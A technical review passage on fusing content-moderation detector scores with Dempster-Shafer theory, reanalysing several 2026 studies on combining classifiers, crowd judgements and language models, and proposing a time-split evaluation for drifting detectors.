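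Stacking is awkward when scores are missing. If detector C goes down, the platform has to fill in a value or keep a separate model for each combination of available detectors, and five detectors have 31 such combinations. With Dempster's rule, the platform assigns C's mass to ignorance and combines the detectors as usual. An average can also skip a missing score, so this is an advantage only over stacking.

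The theory may also help when labels are scarce, because an operator can set a new detector's discount by judgement before there are enough labelled posts to fit a weight. Its clearest advantage is the ignorance mass, which shows whether a score of 0.5 reflects balanced evidence or no evidence. None of the four alternatives makes that distinction.

### Hateful memes

*SafeVchat* (2011), an early use of Dempster-Shafer theory in moderation, combined several classifiers to find misbehaving users of a video chat service. It based the masses of yes-or-no classifiers on their measured performance. The closest recent application is *Adaptive Evidential Fusion for Hateful Meme Classification Utilizing the Dempster–Shafer Theory* (Fatimi, Sabbar and Bekkhoucha, 2026), which trained one classifier on the memes' text and another on their images, discounted each classifier's probabilities, and combined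 them with Dempster's rule.

The classifiers' reliabilities were set in three ways. The first used fixed values based on each classifier's accuracy on validation data. The second gave a classifier more weight on memes for which its probability was closer to 0 or 1. The third used a small neural network trained to imitate the second.

The table includes AUROC, the area under the curve from earlier sections. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen hateful meme scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, counting ties as half, so guessing gives 0.5.

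| Method | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier alone | 66.12% | 0.697 |
| Image classifier alone | 60.71% | 0.627 |
| Average of the two | 63.20% | 0.673 |
| Dempster's rule, fixed reliabilities | 70.35% | 0.687 |
| Dempster's rule, confidence-based reliabilities | 70.43% | 0.696 |
| Dempster's rule, learned reliabilities | 70.20% | 0.708 |
| Prize-winning 2020 system trained on text and images together | 76.50% | 0.811 |

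Dempster's rule can't explain the seven-point accuracy lead over averaging. With two sources and two answers, the rule favours "hateful" exactly when a weighted average of the two scores is above 0.5. If r is a source's reliability (one minus its discount rate), its weight in that average is proportional to r / (1 − r/2). The fixed reliabilities were 0.509 for text and 0.491 for images, which gives weights of about 51% and 49%, so nearly every meme would get the same label as it would from a plain average.

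The study gives two accuracies for what appears to be the same image classifier, 64.78% in one comparison and 60.71% in another. The gap may come from different thresholds or different versions of the classifier.

Accuracy may also be a poor measure for this test. Two other text models that Fatimi and colleagues tried were right on 35.92% and 64.08% of the test memes. Those figures add up to exactly 100%, as they would if one model had flagged every meme and the other none. In that case, flagging nothing would have been more accurate than the average of the two classifiers. By AUROC, the best version of Dempster's rule scored only 0.011 higher than the text classifier alone, and the version with fixed reliabilities scored slightly lower than the text classifier.

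The fixed reliabilities are also a poor measure of how reliable the classifiers are, because they must sum to one. Two classifiers would each get 0.5 whether both were 95% accurate or both guessed at random. Fatimi and colleagues acknowledge another limitation, that a meme's text and image may not provide independent evidence.

### Crowdsourced deepfake detection

*Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (Soprano, Cioci and Mizzaro, 2026) compared Dempster's rule with majority vote, using crowd workers instead of classifiers. The workers judged whether 96 videos were authentic or manipulated, with ten judgements per video. The majority vote counted ties as authentic. For Dempster's rule, the researchers weighted each judgement by the worker's accuracy on the other videos they judged, and assigned the remaining mass to ignorance.

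The videos came from two datasets, with 36 manipulated and 12 authentic videos from each:

| Dataset | Method | Manipulated videos caught | Authentic videos flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV-Deepfake1M | Majority vote | 10 of 36 | 1 of 12 | 43.8% |
| AV-Deepfake1M | Dempster's rule | 13 of 36 | 3 of 12 | 45.8% |
| TMC | Majority vote | 20 of 36 | 1 of 12 | 64.6% |
| TMC | Dempster's rule | 24 of 36 | 2 of 12 | 70.8% |

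Dempster's rule classified four more videos correctly overall, but the difference was not statistically significant in either dataset. The gain also depends on three-quarters of the videos being manipulated. With equal numbers of manipulated and authentic videos and the same error rates, accuracy on AV-Deepfake1M would have fallen from 60% to 56%, while accuracy on TMC would have risen from 74% to 75%.

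This study doesn't isolate the effect of the rule either. When each source assigns mass r, its reliability, to one label and the rest to ignorance, Dempster's rule is a weighted vote in which each vote has weight −log(1 − r). One worker with a reliability of 0.9 outvotes three with a reliability of 0.5, since 2.30 is more than 3 × 0.69. If all the reliabilities are equal, the rule returns the majority label. Any difference between Dempster's rule and majority voting must therefore come from the workers' weights or from how ties are handled.

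Those weights were very uncertain because each worker judged only four videos, so the weight for any one judgement depended on three other answers. A worker who guessed every time had a one in eight chance of getting all three right. The comparison needed a third method, an ordinary weighted vote using the same reliabilities, to show whether Dempster's way of turning reliabilities into weights was better than a simpler one.

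### Court cases with twenty or more scores

Dempster's rule had its worst result on a legal prediction task. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026) tested several ways of combining evidence on 1,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The task was to predict from the facts of a case whether the Court had found at least one violation, which it had in 89.8% of the cases. A simple word-frequency model scored each paragraph of the facts, and each method combined the roughly 20 to 25 paragraph scores per case into a single score.

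The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better:

| Method | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the paragraph scores | 0.834 | 0.111 |
| Belief propagation (gives overlapping paragraphs less weight) | 0.820 | 0.198 |
| Bayesian odds (naive Bayes) | 0.817 | 0.222 |
| Highest paragraph score | 0.755 | 0.140 |
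| Dempster's rule | 0.541 | 0.150 |

Saka attributes the failure to saturation. Combining more than twenty confident masses pushes the result so close to 0 or 1 that it no longer ranks the cases.

A language model scored the nine paragraphs of one case between 0.56 and 0.97, with a mean of 0.79. If none of the scores had an ignorance term, Dempster's rule would give odds of about five million to one that the Court found a violation. Naive Bayes gave a probability of only 0.12, although the Court had found a violation.

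These results are so far apart because of the prior. The base rate is 89.8%, so a calibrated paragraph score of 0.8 is evidence against a violation. Saka describes dividing out the prior for the Bayesian method but not for Dempster's rule. Both saturation and the base-rate error may therefore have affected the study's results. The base-rate error would favour the common answer here, "violation".

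The reported figures are consistent with almost total saturation. Suppose Dempster's rule gave 920 cases a score of 1 and the other 80 a score of 0, and the Court found a violation in 64 of those 80. The AUROC would then be 0.54 and the Brier score 0.150, almost exactly as reported.

Multiplying likelihood ratios can also cause saturation, as Dempster's rule does. In a later part of the study, Saka multiplied about 25 likelihood ratios per case without reducing their weight. The resulting probability was 0.000 for 96% of the cases, and the AUROC fell to 0.68. Raising each ratio to the power 1/√K, where K is the number of paragraphs, brought the AUROC back to about 0.81. With 25 paragraphs, this weights the evidence as if it came from five independent sources.

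A moderation platform would rarely combine so many sources that depend on each other so closely. One model scored all the paragraphs, which described the same events, whereas a platform might run three to nine detectors that differ at least somewhat. Saka also doesn't describe discounting the paragraphs by their measured reliability. The result is a strong reason not to apply the rule to many scores from one model, such as a score for each sentence of a long post. *GSAR* (Kamelhar, 2026), which checks AI-written incident reports, similarly leaves out full Dempster-Shafer combination because the software tools supplying the evidence are not independent.

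Dempster's rule can improve calibration when the sources are fewer and less related. Usama and Jung combined audio and text, and found that the absolute correlation between the two sources' errors averaged 0.16 across emotion classes. They report that expected calibration error fell from 0.153 to 0.042, and explain that the rule should come close to the correct Bayesian answer when errors are only weakly correlated.

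### What a conformal guarantee covers

Saka also passed each method's scores through a conformal layer, which limited the damage from Dempster's rule. Conformal prediction returns a set of answers instead of always choosing one. In Saka's version, it works as follows:

1. Score a sample of labelled cases, and separate them by their true answer.
2. For each answer, find the support that it receives in at least 90% of the cases where it is true. The support is the case's score for "violation" and one minus the score for "no violation".
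3. For a new case, keep every answer whose support reaches that level.
4. If one answer remains, decide the case automatically. If both remain, send it to a reviewer.

The set will contain the true answer at least 90% of the time, however poor the scores are, as long as the new cases come from the same source as the labelled ones. But the guarantee applies to all the sets together, including those that contain both answers, and not to the automatic decisions alone.

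In the illustration with 920 scores of 1 and 80 scores of 0, the conformal layer would keep both answers for the 920 cases and only "no violation" for the other 80. The sets would include the correct answer in 93.6% of cases, which is above the target, but 64 of the 80 automatic decisions would be wrong. In Saka's test, about three-quarters of the automatic decisions based on Dempster's rule were wrong, compared with about 15% for belief propagation and Bayesian odds. Violations were so common that deciding "no violation" on weak evidence was usually a mistake, so the high error rate doesn't mean that Dempster's rule ranked the cases backwards.

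Saka then dropped Dempster's rule, recalibrated the scores and set separate thresholds for "violation" and "no violation" to keep errors below a limit. With a 95% accuracy target, the new system decided 14% of cases automatically and was right on 96.8% of them. The original conformal system decided 29% and was right on 85.9%, which is less accurate than calling every case a violation. The new system still exceeded its error limit for "no violation", the rarer answer, in 46% of random splits of the data, because there were too few such cases to set the threshold reliably.

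Harmful posts are the rare class in moderation, so a platform would face the same difficulty. To show with 95% confidence that a system misses fewer than 5% of harmful posts, the platform needs at least 59 labelled harmful posts with no misses. If 2% of posts are harmful, finding that many means labelling about 2,950 randomly chosen posts, and more if the system misses any. The guarantee also weakens when new posts no longer resemble the labelled ones.

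### Voting and stacking with correlated errors

Simpler methods also do worse when sources share errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly. A majority vote of all 15 was correct on 84.3%, which was lower than the score of each of the four best models alone.

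The models' average accuracy was about 75%. If their errors had been independent, a vote of 15 such models would have been right about 98% of the time. But when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often failed to select the right answer.

Dempster's rule with equal discounts would have chosen the same answers as the vote. Manrique and colleagues conclude that improvements must come from better models or access to legal sources, not from consensus. Their experiment supports this conclusion for equal votes, but they did not test weights based on each model's record, which would at least have given the four best models more influence.

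Voting has worked better with moderation classifiers that were closer in accuracy. Santos, dos Santos and colleagues (2026), in *All together against hate*, fine-tuned five language models on the same football tweets to recognise racism, sexism and ableism. The best single model had an accuracy of 88.94%, a majority vote reached 89.19%, and an average weighted by each model's accuracy on each class reached 89.57%. On about 1,600 test tweets, the weighted average classified about ten more correctly than the best model did. Its weights appear to come from the same test set, which would overstate the gain.

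Choosing classifiers that make different errors may help more. The winning entry in a 2026 competition on harmful German tweets, described in *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht, 2026), used a plain majority vote of nine fine-tuned models. The models formed three groups of three, and those in each group shared a language model and training method. The team favoured accurate groups whose scores on different parts of the data were weakly correlated.

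The system came first on all four tasks, which covered calls to action, threats to the democratic order, violence and defamation. In cross-validation, removing the third group lowered the F1 score by 2.3 to 8.3 points, though part of that loss came from having fewer votes. The first two groups were unanimous on about nine tweets in ten, so the third could change the result only on the rest.

Selecting combinations this way carries a risk. On the violence task, the combinations that did best in cross-validation tended to do worse on the hidden test. The competition shows that a well-chosen vote is a strong baseline, but Steigerwald and colleagues didn't try Dempster's rule, so it is unknown whether belief functions would have improved the result.

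*LLM Safety From Within* (2026) tested stacking on detectors that read the internal activations of four language models to identify harmful prompts and responses. A small neural network combined the detectors' outputs. The best single detector had an average F1 score of 86.7, and the best stack, which used three detectors, reached 87.7. Three of the seven stacks that included the best single detector scored below it. Adding a detector can therefore make the result worse, even though a trained combiner can in principle learn to ignore an unhelpful one.

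### A test with drifting moderation classifiers

No published study seems to have tested discounted combination on several moderation classifiers whose reliability changes over time. Fatimi and colleagues used a fixed dataset, and Hu and colleagues estimated each source's overall reliability once, from training data. Xin and colleagues studied changing toxicity and made recall on harmful comments their main safety objective, but they monitored and updated a single classifier.

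A useful test would run four or five detectors on a year of posts from one platform. The detectors should include two toxicity scorers with related training data, a guard model and a commercial API. None should have been trained on the test posts. Reviewers would label a weighted random sample from each month under the platform's rules.

The researchers should split the data by time. They could use the first three months to calibrate the detectors and fit every method, then test the methods on each later month, giving them only labels from earlier months. A random split would put new slang in both the training and test data and hide the drift. Every method should receive the same labels at the same time, because otherwise one could score better just by having newer labels.

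The baselines should include the best single detector, the mean calibrated score, a majority vote and a stacked regression refitted every month. Another possible baseline is the method in *AEGIS* (2024), which chooses among several safety classifiers at random, in proportion to weights that it adjusts as new results arrive. Its total loss is guaranteed to stay close to that of the single classifier that performs best over the whole period, but this is a modest standard when the best classifier changes during the year.

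Four comparisons would separate the parts of the Dempster-Shafer procedure:

| Comparison | Effect it isolates |
|---|---|
| Dempster's rule with monthly discounts, against the same rule with the original discounts | Updating the reliabilities |
| Dempster's rule, against a weighted average of log-odds based on the same reliabilities | The combination rule |
| Dempster's rule, against the cautious rule with the same discounts | The treatment of shared evidence |
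| Dempster's rule with monthly discounts, against stacking refitted on the same labels | Explicit discounts instead of learned weights |

The researchers should calibrate each method's output on the same earlier labels before comparing the methods. They should then report the remaining calibration error for each month and language, since a good yearly average could hide a failure after a model update.

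The main measure of detection should be recall at a fixed false-positive rate. If 2% of 100,000 posts are harmful, a false-positive rate of 0.5% means flagging 490 of the 98,000 benign posts, and recall is the share of the 2,000 harmful posts caught at that rate. Researchers should set the threshold using data from earlier months, as a live platform would, so they also need to report how much the actual false-positive rate differs from 0.5%.

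About 470 harmful posts would be enough to detect a five-percentage-point difference in recall between two methods, assuming that 10% of the posts are caught only by one method and 5% only by the other. A sample of that size would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Comparing the methods month by month would take about 470 harmful posts in each month.

A test with a fixed review budget would show whether the ignorance mass is useful. Each method could send 1,000 of the 100,000 posts to reviewers, would decide the rest automatically, and would be scored on the total cost of missed harm and wrongful removals. The test should run Dempster's rule twice, once choosing posts for review by expected cost alone and once also using ignorance and conflict. If the second version did no better, the test would not have shown that ignorance and conflict help choose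 posts for review, though they might still help match posts to the right reviewer.

The researchers should repeat the test with 50, 200, 1,000 and 5,000 labels, and remove one detector halfway through the year. Dempster-Shafer theory most plausibly has an advantage when labels are scarce or a detector is missing. If Dempster's rule beat stacking only with 50 or 200 labels, a platform could use it for a new language or detector and switch to stacking once it had more labels. If a weighted average with the same reliabilities did equally well, the platform could keep updating the discounts and use the average instead of Dempster's rule.
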